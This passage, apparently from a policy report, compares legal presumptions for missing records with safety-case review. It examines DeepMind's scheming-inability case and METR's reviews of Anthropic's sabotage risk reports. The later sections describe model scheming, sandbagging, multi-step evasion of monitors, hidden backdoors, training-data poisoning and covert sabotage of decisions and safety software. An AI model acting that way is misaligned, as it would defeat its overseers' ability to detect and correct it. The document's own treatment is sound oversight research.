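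The Justice Department objects to liability based on a hiring method's effects alone, regardless of who keeps the data, and none of its criticism is about missing records. Employers can still face claims based on effects alone under the civil rights statute itself and under several states' laws.

Section 5097 of California's Business and Professions Code requires an accountant's audit files to let an experienced outsider understand what work the accountant did, what evidence it produced and who reviewed it. If the files do not document a procedure, the law presumes that the accountant did not perform it. The accountant can rebut this presumption by showing that the work more likely than not took place.

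American presumptions come in two strengths. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, a presumption in a civil case normally shifts only the burden of production, so the party it is used against must produce some evidence but doesn't take on the burden of persuasion. California's presumption about audit files shifts the burden of persuasion too. Suppose a law presumed that emails without a record had no approval, and a manager then testified that she remembered approving tx-31. Under the weaker kind of presumption, her testimony might be enough to leave the other side having to prove that the email wasn't approved. Under the stronger kind, the firm would lose unless the judge found her account more likely true than not. A proposal for a "rebuttable presumption" in AI audits is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

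California's rule is harsh on honest accountants who did the work and forgot to document it, but they know in advance exactly what to record, and the records are their own. The presumption is also narrow because it covers only the auditor's work. An incomplete file does not show that the client's accounts are wrong. An AI audit standard could apply almost the same rule to auditors. Under that standard, an auditor who reported testing a model for dangerous abilities but had no record of the tests would be presumed not to have run them.

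Even where no statute requires a record, a court may decide that a careful company would have kept one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not fully excuse a missing log by showing that its competitors don't keep one either. The paper also argues that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, can influence what American courts consider reasonable. A logging standard might therefore create something like a legal duty before any legislature acts.

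### Products and AI in European law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and liability does not depend on fault. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But the manufacturer of a complicated AI system will hold most of the evidence.

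Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal" once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and can take steps to keep them confidential. Defendants can also ask for evidence from claimants.

Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply. The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

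The directive covers the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. Suppose an AI agent on someone's home computer deletes their family photographs. The owner shows that the photographs were there before the agent ran and gone afterwards, and asks for the agent's logs. If the developer has the logs and refuses to hand them over, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

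If the developer never kept logs, it has none to disclose, and this presumption does not arise. The directive partly closes that loophole. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, a product breaches a safety requirement if it lacks a legally required means of logging. But the AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, and the EU has deferred them to December 2027. Even then, they are unlikely to cover an agent that tidies photographs.

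A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the owner would face excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical complexity, and can show that they are likely. This applies even if nobody withheld or lost anything, so it covers evidence that nobody knows how to check as well as evidence that nobody recorded. Courts will have to interpret "likely". If they take it to mean more likely than not, the presumption will add little in countries where that is already the ordinary civil standard, although many European courts expect something closer to certainty.

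The directive would not help the client in the email case. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it compensates for injury and damage to property or data, but not for the commercial harm from a leaked document.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have gone further. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose or preserve evidence. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The court could then have presumed that this breach caused the AI system's output, if that was reasonably likely. Disobeying one order could therefore have helped the claimant establish both breach and causation, two of the hardest steps in the case. The EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025, as Kierans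 and colleagues note.

The AI Act itself relies on fines. A company that gives national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching most of the duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3 percent. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €20 million for an incomplete answer and €60 million for the breach that answer might conceal. At those maximums, the company could pay less for hiding a known breach than for admitting it, as long as the breach never came to light.

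The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million for breaking the EU's rules. The same maximum applies if they ignore a request for information, answer it incompletely or refuse access to a model for evaluation. In each case, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that plainly admits it has lost a log has not given an incomplete answer, so the fines apply more to concealment than to poor record-keeping. They also don't establish what the missing information would have shown.

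### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | What the decision-maker presumes | How the other side rebuts it | Is fault needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Contra proferentem* | A contract term is still unclear, usually after other evidence | The reading less favorable to the drafter | Evidence of what the parties meant, or of joint drafting | No |
| *Armory v Delamirie* | A wrongdoer fails to produce the object in dispute | The highest value it could have had | Producing the object | Yes, he had wrongly kept the jewel |
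| Rule 37(e), adverse inference | A party loses electronic evidence that it should have kept for a lawsuit | The evidence was unfavorable, if the court so decides | Showing reasonable steps, a substitute or an innocent reason | Yes, intent to deprive the other side |
| *Mt. Clemens* | An employer lacks proper time records, and a worker proves unpaid work | The worker's reasonable estimate of the hours | Precise figures, or evidence that the estimate is unreasonable | Only the failure to keep records |
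| Uniform Guidelines | An employer lacks impact data, and a group is underrepresented in the job | Adverse impact, if the agency so decides | Other evidence about the hiring method's effects | Only the failure to keep data |
| California audit files | An auditor's file does not document a procedure | The auditor did not perform it | Proof that the auditor more likely than not did | Only the failure to document |
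| Product Liability Directive, refusal | A defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has | The product was defective | Evidence that it was not | No |
| Product Liability Directive, difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Evidence against either | No |
| AI Liability Directive (abandoned) | A defendant disobeys an order to disclose or preserve evidence | A breach of the duty of care | Evidence of compliance with the duty | Only the disobedience |

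Very few of these rules let a gap prove a violation by itself. The boy had to show that the shop took his jewel, the pottery workers had to show that they had done unpaid work, and the owner of the photographs has to make the claim plausible before the court will order anything. California's rule comes closest to an exception, but it concerns a document that the professional's job includes writing. A rule that counted every gap in an AI developer's records as a failure would go further than most of these laws do.

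### When no rule protects the party without the records

A default can also count gaps against the person under investigation, as happened at Michigan's unemployment agency. Between 2013 and 2015, the agency looked for benefit fraud with a system called MiDAS, which made many of its findings without human review. Claimants sued agency officials and contractors, and the federal appeals court's 2019 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* describes their account of how the system worked.

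The agency had employers' wage reports for each quarter but often lacked weekly figures, so MiDAS spread the quarterly total evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would treat her as earning $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have been working while she claimed benefits.

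MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. If the person did not reply within ten days, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud, and the person could owe a penalty of four times the benefits. A missing reply counted as proof of guilt, although the claimant knew the least about what the system had done and why. When the state later reviewed 22,427 fully automated findings, it concluded that 20,965 (93 percent) did not involve fraud.

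In practice, the software had moved the burden of proof to the claimants, whatever the formal rule was. A rule modeled on *Mt. Clemens* would have stopped the process at the first step by barring the agency from using its own lack of weekly figures against a claimant before she had a chance to challenge the estimate. The appeals court let the claimants' due process claim against officials go forward, but by then many people had already lost tax refunds or wages.

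*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" for people who challenge automated systems in court. A court will not order a company to open its system until the challenger shows why access is necessary, and the challenger often cannot show that without access. The paper surveys all 24 proceedings in which people contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and finds that courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

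In one of the refusals, a California court in 2015 thought that published studies and expert testimony were sufficient, although much of that evidence came from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it. In 2021 a New Jersey court ordered access, noting that the developer had written six of the seven validation studies. The defence in that case could cite FST, a similar program whose source code another court had already opened to review. An audit of that code had found that FST dropped some weakly informative parts of the DNA profile, which its documentation did not reveal and which could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

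The threshold in the Product Liability Directive is meant to break this circle. A claimant has to make the claim plausible, which is easier than proving that a particular piece of source code is necessary. A company that then refuses to disclose the evidence faces a presumption against it. Whether this works will depend on how much evidence national courts require for plausibility.

### Objections

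A presumption that punishes refusal pressures companies to reveal trade secrets. A developer with a safe model could prefer to lose a case rather than let a competitor's expert read its valuable code, and the presumption would then be false. This is a fair objection to any rule that offers only full disclosure or defeat, but it is weaker where a court can limit who sees the material, as the directive provides. Cen and colleagues add that one kind of access can often replace another. A challenger who cannot see a model's internals might learn as much by querying it many times, given enough computing power and the relevant user logs. A company that refuses every such substitute has a much weaker excuse than one that refuses only to hand over its source code.

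The second objection is that these rules can punish parties who lost records honestly. The Rule 37(e) advisory committee lists a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service and a malicious software attack as ways to lose evidence despite reasonable care. It also tells courts to consider a party's resources and experience. *Mt. Clemens* and California's rule are less forgiving, but they apply to producers who knew beforehand which records to keep. AI audits could sensibly follow the same distinction. It is largely fair for an auditor to resolve a gap against a developer that broke a specific logging duty, but less fair if the developer did not foresee which detail would matter three years later.

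A strict rule may also lead companies to keep far too much. The drafters of Rule 37(e) said that inconsistent earlier case law had led parties afraid of severe sanctions to spend "excessive effort and money" on preservation. For AI companies, the excess records are often other people's conversations. In May 2025, a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the duty to keep saving new logs ended that September. A requirement to keep a short record of each approval would have intruded on users' privacy much less than keeping everything for fear of losing something.

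The most serious objection is that courts and safety reviewers have different aims. A court has to decide between two parties, and it can do so fairly without discovering the truth. Nobody ever learned what the chimney sweep's jewel was worth. If it was a poor one, the goldsmith overpaid, but most people would think it was his own fault.

A safety reviewer needs to know what the model will do. Presuming that it is dangerous because its developer lost some test results may be a good reason to withhold approval, depending on the consequences of error, but the reviewer learns nothing new about the model from the presumption. The presumption would also be a poor basis for other decisions. An engineer could not use it to decide which safeguard to improve, and an insurer who treated a hundred presumed defects as a hundred real ones would misjudge the risk. Awarding damages for missing evidence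 does not remove a danger either, because a developer that loses a lawsuit for refusing to disclose its test results can pay and keep running the same model.

When test results for an AI system are lost, asking the developer to run the tests again is often better than applying a presumption, if the same version of the model still exists. Cen and colleagues point out that companies update and retire models, so sometimes it does not. Requiring developers to keep the model itself for a few years might therefore do more for safety than a presumption about the missing results.

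## Vague terms and unresolved doubts in a safety case

Rerunning a lost test doesn't help a reviewer if the developer never made clear what the test was supposed to prove. A safety case can also fall short because a key term is undefined or a known doubt is unanswered. Safety engineers assume by default that the duty-holder, the organisation responsible for the risk, has to argue that its system is safe. If the duty-holder doesn't address a hazard, the reviewer has no argument about that hazard to accept.

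### Claims, evidence and gaps in knowledge

A claim in a safety case is a statement about the system, such as "this pump will not deliver too much insulin". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several small claims together support a larger one.

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) point out that each link in a safety argument is an assertion that itself needs support. A stress test supports a claim about a component only if the test was suitable, the testers followed the procedure and they tested the right version. If the developer cannot justify the link, a reader has no reason to believe the argument, however good the test report looks.

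An *assurance deficit* is any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. Every safety case has some. Suppose a safety case claims that a program always returns an answer, but nobody has checked its code for infinite loops. The check might support the claim or refute it, so the reviewer should ask how likely a check is to find a loop.

A developer can reduce a deficit by changing the design, restricting how people use the system, adding an independent source of evidence, or doing more of the testing it has already done. A design change might add a hardware backup to software that nobody can fully verify. The University of York's *Assurance deficits* notes that restrictions can be temporary, since the operator may be able to relax them as it learns how the system behaves. The firm with the email agent could let the agent write only to a short list of addresses until its new approval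 log has worked reliably for a few months.

The developer can also leave a deficit alone if closing it would cost more than the risk justifies. Hawkins and colleagues say the developer should show that contrary evidence probably doesn't exist, or that little else in the case depends on the point in doubt. In their insulin pump example, the doubt is whether a word processor might have corrupted the design document. They consider this tolerable because nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor, and tests of the finished pump would expose a wrong design.

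A defeater is more specific than a deficit. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions". The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. The operator could answer it by measuring the wind at that height or by keeping the drone low. Other defeaters challenge the evidence rather than the claim. If the wind gauge is faulty, the drone may still be safe, but the reading no longer helps to prove it.

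Developers often do a poor job of recording defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine a claim in a safety case. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 requirements for documenting a defeater, including who raised it and their expertise, how serious it is, what risk remains after the fix, and whether it has been resolved. They also want developers to keep a record of rejected doubts, because the finished safety case won't show why developers rejected them.

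### The outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause such harm even if its goals were bad. To do so, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, such as knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them. As evidence, DeepMind cited tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly.

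*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is based on roughly four person-months of work by six people, who each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had only limited contact with DeepMind, unlike the research group METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review contains no reply from DeepMind, so the company's side of the dispute has to come from its earlier papers.

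The reviewers found that the case was unusually open about its structure and weak points, but that much of what they needed was missing or unclear.

| What the reviewers needed | What they found | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports | Unclear whether DeepMind used it to approve the model or meant it as research | Judged it by the standard for a deployment decision |
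| A definition of "severe harm" | None in the case | Set their own thresholds |
| The meaning of "internal deployment" | Either Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Considered both and found substantial exposure either way |
| A model of the system and its surroundings | None supplied | Built one with 11 components |
| A criticality analysis, which determines how rigorous the case has to be | None supplied | Did their own and rated the criticality as high |
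| A structured log of hazards, and targets for reducing risk | None published | Noted that they had no access to any that exist |
| The "threat modelling and examples" cited for one premise | A short paragraph comparing AI systems with human employees | Treated it as an analogy and looked for counterexamples |

Their system model includes the language model, its memory, the tools it can use, the software that monitors it and the people who review its work. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The other parts can supply what the model lacks. A prompt may include details of how the model is monitored, which it would otherwise have to find out, and a series of harmless-looking steps may get past a monitor that checks each step separately.

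The criticality rating combined how bad the harm could be, how many people and systems it could reach, and how easily someone could stop it. The reviewers couldn't assume anyone would stop it in time, because scheming is covert by definition. For cars or aircraft, a similar rating would trigger the strictest requirements for evidence.

The premise about threat modelling is that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind needs this premise to explain why a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause such harm. In support, DeepMind argues that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. The reviewers call this "an intuitive analogy". DeepMind itself had listed reasons the analogy might fail, for instance that AI systems work much faster than people and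 that developers may have commercial reasons to watch them less closely.

The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

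These cases refute the premise as DeepMind worded it. DeepMind could fairly answer that it meant deliberate harm, and that a saboteur, unlike someone making a mistake, has to avoid suspicion. But the accidents weaken the analogy, because they show that ordinary controls can let a disastrous change through, and a saboteur could pass off the same change as a mistake.

The first of the reviewers' choices in the table is the most debatable. If DeepMind meant the case purely as research, it had no obligation to publish a hazard log with it. DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, which suggests the case was research. But the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, and a company that cites a safety argument when it releases a model can expect readers to treat the argument as a reason for the release. DeepMind could have settled the question by stating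 the purpose of the case in a sentence.

The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, a standard way to counter safety case writers' bias towards finding their system safe. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, likewise wants the writers to look for ways their own system may be unsafe.

### Four ways to read "severe harm"

The top claim of DeepMind's safety case is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". In a separate 2025 paper, DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It excluded harms that happen regularly, such as car crashes, and included human extinction, but left the threshold between them open, saying that society should decide.

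The reviewers answered that society has reached no consensus, so DeepMind must make clear what scale of harm its case covers. They are right, because only DeepMind can say which harms it had in mind when it designed its tests and argument. It can still reasonably leave society to decide how much harm is tolerable.

A reviewer can read a vague term like "severe harm" charitably, in whatever sense makes the argument work. If it means a catastrophe for humanity, the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm is fairly easy to believe. Reading charitably is sensible when trying to understand a new kind of argument, but risky when deciding whether to approve a model, because people who hear that the model "cannot cause severe harm" may assume that this rules out a two-billion-dollar outage.

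The reviewer can instead ask the developer, which takes little effort. The DeepMind reviewers asked about the top claim and came to understand that it was intentionally broad, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. A question about the threshold might have been less productive, since DeepMind had already declined in print to set one. Any answer should also go into the safety case. Otherwise the next reader will have the same vague words, and the developer could explain them differently.

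The third option is for the reviewer to supply a definition, as the DeepMind reviewers did. They took severe harm to mean a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based this on a New York law and a scale used by a British security agency, but the two don't quite agree. The New York law, as the reviewers describe it, covers death or severe injury to more than 50 people, so an accident that killed 60 would qualify under the law but fall short of the reviewers' threshold.

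Supplying a definition let the reviewers proceed, but they were then assessing a claim DeepMind had never made, and DeepMind could disown the result. The choice of threshold also affects which evidence counts, as the two accidents show.

| Threshold for "severe harm" | CrowdStrike, estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone | Knight Capital, over $460 million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: significant harm to humanity | Probably not severe | Not severe |
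| The reviewers: more than $1 billion | Severe | Not severe |
| A customer that can tolerate losses of up to $10 million | Severe | Severe |

Knight Capital does not count as severe harm under the reviewers' own definition, so only one of their two main counterexamples works. A threshold of $400 million would have been no more arbitrary than theirs and would have included Knight Capital.

Finally, a reviewer can apply *contra proferentem* and credit the developer with only the weakest claim that the text supports. "Severe" might refer only to the worst outcomes, so this reviewer would accept at most that DeepMind has argued against a catastrophe for humanity, and would record that the case does not address anything smaller. The charitable reviewer may settle on the same threshold, but the strict reviewer tells the reader how little the claim covers.

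The DeepMind reviewers counted the 11 tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests, because nine of them depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably do this kind of task in tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks basic situational awareness in real use.

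They reached a similar conclusion about the five stealth tests. Only two gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support, and another two were weak evidence against it. In one of those two, which tested decision sabotage, current models swayed people's choices 35 to 56 percent of the time without being caught.

The reviewer should first ask the developer what a vague term means, because only asking can resolve the ambiguity. If the developer doesn't answer, the weakest reading is a better default than the charitable one. It may make a good safety case look weaker than it is, but the developer can correct that with a sentence, while a reader misled by a charitable reading may never find out. A reviewer's own definition is still useful for checking whether the case would cover a harm that a particular reader cares about, as long as the reviewer labels the definition as their own.

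One objection is that strict reading would make safety cases even longer. Hawkins and colleagues already complain of "voluminous, rambling" arguments whose writers include material just in case it matters, and a developer that expects to be penalized for every vague term will define them all. A reviewer can limit this by applying the strict reading only to terms the top claim depends on. In DeepMind's safety case, these would be "severe harm", the two abilities and the deployment.

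### Does an open defeater sink the case?

The DeepMind review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already published. One of those ten is that the model might have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged that its defeaters were important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

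The reviewers concluded, "If a safety case has unmitigated defeaters then the residual risks cannot be accepted." They allow a doubt to remain if the developer has assessed the risk it leaves, told the people affected by the decision, and obtained someone's acceptance. They object to a developer listing a doubt and then proceeding as if that resolved it.

In August 2026, Barrett and Bloomfield took a different approach with a new team in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that share workplaces with people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The team first tried to use DeepMind's safety case the way a car maker uses a supplier's safety case for a component.

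This didn't work because DeepMind's case assumed the oversight at Google, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the figure the April reviewers had used for severe harm. The team therefore limited the agent to product development and added controls on the code it writes. It also changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence about them.

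The resulting case has 18 defeaters, 17 of them unresolved. According to the paper, an unresolved defeater shows where the developer needs more evidence or a better argument, and should not be treated as evidence that the case will fail.

The two papers seem to conflict mostly because they consider different decisions. One of RobotCorp's open defeaters is that the agent may act faster than anyone overseeing it can respond. That is a good reason not to give the agent access to the robots' code today. It is also a good reason to spend money on faster controls, which doesn't put anyone at risk from the robots.

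But the August view is too optimistic about some of the doubts on its list. For example, employees who work with the agent for a long time may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The team rates this doubt as serious and notes that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve it. If a developer marks such a doubt as "more evidence needed", it will never be resolved. The developer has to restrict the agent, redesign the work around it, or find someone with the authority to accept the risk.

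Reviewers could also misapply the April rule by simply counting the defeaters in a developer's document. A developer that listed none would then do better than DeepMind, which supplied half of the objections to its own case. The rule is fair only if reviewers give an unanswered doubt the same weight whoever raised it.

### The Nimrod's open hazards

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave had earlier led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

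The defence company BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. According to the Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, and hazard H73, a fire in the area of the hot pipe, was in both.

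At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems misled the project team and QinetiQ into thinking it had completed the safety case properly. The ministry then accepted the safety case with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The Review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

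BAE Systems had identified the right hazard and correctly recorded it as unresolved. This made no difference, because nobody made acceptance of the case depend on resolving it. So the August view of open defeaters is safe only where someone has the power to withhold approval until the work is done, and uses it. At the point of acceptance, the stricter April rule is better.

The strict rule would not have been enough on its own, because the Review also found errors of fact, analysis and risk classification throughout the work. A contractor that has to close every hazard before handing over the case may close some of them badly, and a hazard marked "Closed" looks more reassuring than one marked "Open". Reviewers who apply the rule should therefore check a sample of the closed hazards. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that rubber-stamp a decision, and a case can fit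 that description even when every hazard in it is marked closed.

### Putting a number on the remaining doubt

The April reviewers wanted DeepMind to quantify the risk left by its unanswered doubts. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how large that risk can be even when an expert is nearly sure that a system is safe.

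Let P be the probability that the system fails on one use. Nobody knows P exactly. An expert is willing to say only that P is at most y, with confidence 1 − x, so x is the expert's doubt. The calculation takes the worst situation that fits this statement. If the expert is right, P is as high as the claim allows, which is y. If the expert is wrong, the system fails every time, so P is 1. The chance of failure on the next use is then

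(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Suppose the expert is 99 percent confident that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. Then x is 0.01, y is 0.001, and the worst case is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 0.011. This is about 11 times the expert's claimed failure rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt. If the expert claimed one failure in a million uses with the same confidence, the worst case would still be about 0.010.

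Doubt about a safety case has to include the possibility that the whole assessment is mistaken. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of assessments that went badly wrong.

The problem arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The software that shuts down the reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, but experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported that figure. A review of the rest of the plant then showed that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable. At one stage people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as certain.

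Under the formula, if an expert is 99 percent confident of one failure in 10,000, the worst-case probability of failure is about 0.0101, ten times too high to count as one in 1,000. For this reasoning to work, the expert would need to be 99.91 percent confident. The regulators accepted the looser figure of one in 1,000 on other grounds, such as the quality of the development process, and extensive tests later supported it.

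Bishop and colleagues call the result too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone. It is so conservative because they assume that a system worse than the claim always fails. A single successful use disproves that, and further successes quickly lower the worst case. The table shows this for an expert who starts out 99 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0005.

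| Uses without a failure | Worst-case chance of failure on the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 |

Even so, the worst case never falls below 0.0005, however long the system runs without failing. Most experts would find this too strict, since a very long run of successes suggests a much lower failure rate. The method allows a lower worst case if the expert assigns some probability to the system having no faults. An expert who puts that probability at 50 percent gets a worst case of about 0.0003 after 50 successful uses and 0.0002 after 1,000.

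The number also gives only the chance of failure on the next use. Suppose a buyer wants to know the chance that the system in the first example, with a worst case of 0.011, will survive 100 uses. Multiplying 0.989 by itself 100 times gives about 33 percent, which is far too low because it counts the expert's 1 percent doubt again with each use. That doubt is about whether the system is bad at all, so it should count only once. The correct worst case is 0.99 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent.

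*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that the worst-case assumption for one question can give an unjustifiably optimistic answer to another. Assessors use these assumptions to be careful when information is incomplete. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the assumptions do not represent what the assessor believes.

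For a frontier model, the starting figure is clearly too harsh. Nobody expects a scheming model to cause a disaster every time someone uses it, and people have used Gemini 2.5 Pro many times without one. But the reductions in the table are harder to obtain than they would be for a reactor's software, because they require tests that the model cannot tell from real use and a reliable way to recognise a failure. A month without a visible failure is weak evidence if the harm takes longer to appear. The DeepMind reviewers describe ways a model could weaken safety software so that a later model could exploit the damage months or years afterwards.

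The required failure rate may also be extremely low. The reviewers say the usual standard for systems that could cause severe harm is about one failure in a billion. Until a system has a record of successful use, its worst-case failure rate is at least as large as the expert's doubt about its safety, so the expert would have to be at least 99.9999999 percent sure. Nobody can honestly claim to be that sure about a new model, which is another reason to rely on safeguards as well as tests.

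The developer must define a failure before anyone can do these calculations. Nobody can be 99 percent confident that the chance of "severe harm" is below some number without knowing whether a loss of $460 million counts.

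## Evidence the developer withholds: what outside reviewers have done

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company and worked largely from what it had published. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had much better access to Anthropic. Anthropic has shown it confidential material and then kept some of that material from the public. According to its *Updates*, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, along with a longer assessment of how fast the company's research is speeding up.

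Anthropic uses a risk report much like a safety case, to argue that some danger from its models is low. When Anthropic removes a passage that METR has already read, METR has evidence that the public lacks. METR then has to tell readers how far to trust a conclusion when they cannot see all the evidence for it.

### October 2025: small redactions, marked in place

The first review was of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding backdoors in code or poisoning its successors' training data. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

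For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, a critique by its own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. METR also interviewed key employees and had Anthropic complete an "assurance checklist" to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

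Such answers need checking, as do the letters that managers sign for financial auditors. METR followed up on several points, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for redacting text. Some passages would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and others would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, and METR assessed four things:

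- the scope of the redactions
- whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether any of the hidden text was material to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions justified on balance. They were fairly small and covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters its training data. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing was missing elsewhere.

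Only a few redactions mattered to METR's assessment. They concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the details private but recommended that it summarise them. The final report said that METR had received and used an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for improvements in algorithms, but it did not give the number.

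### Three grades for each claim

METR graded the report's main claims on three criteria. *Adequacy of information* is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities it could easily have cleared up by sharing more. *Analytical rigor* is whether the reasoning supports the claim. *Agreement* is whether METR thinks there is strong evidence for the claim, in the report or from other sources. METR can therefore agree with a claim that the report fails to establish.

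| Anthropic's claim | Adequacy of information | Analytical rigor | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 adds little risk by sabotaging safety research | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Agree |
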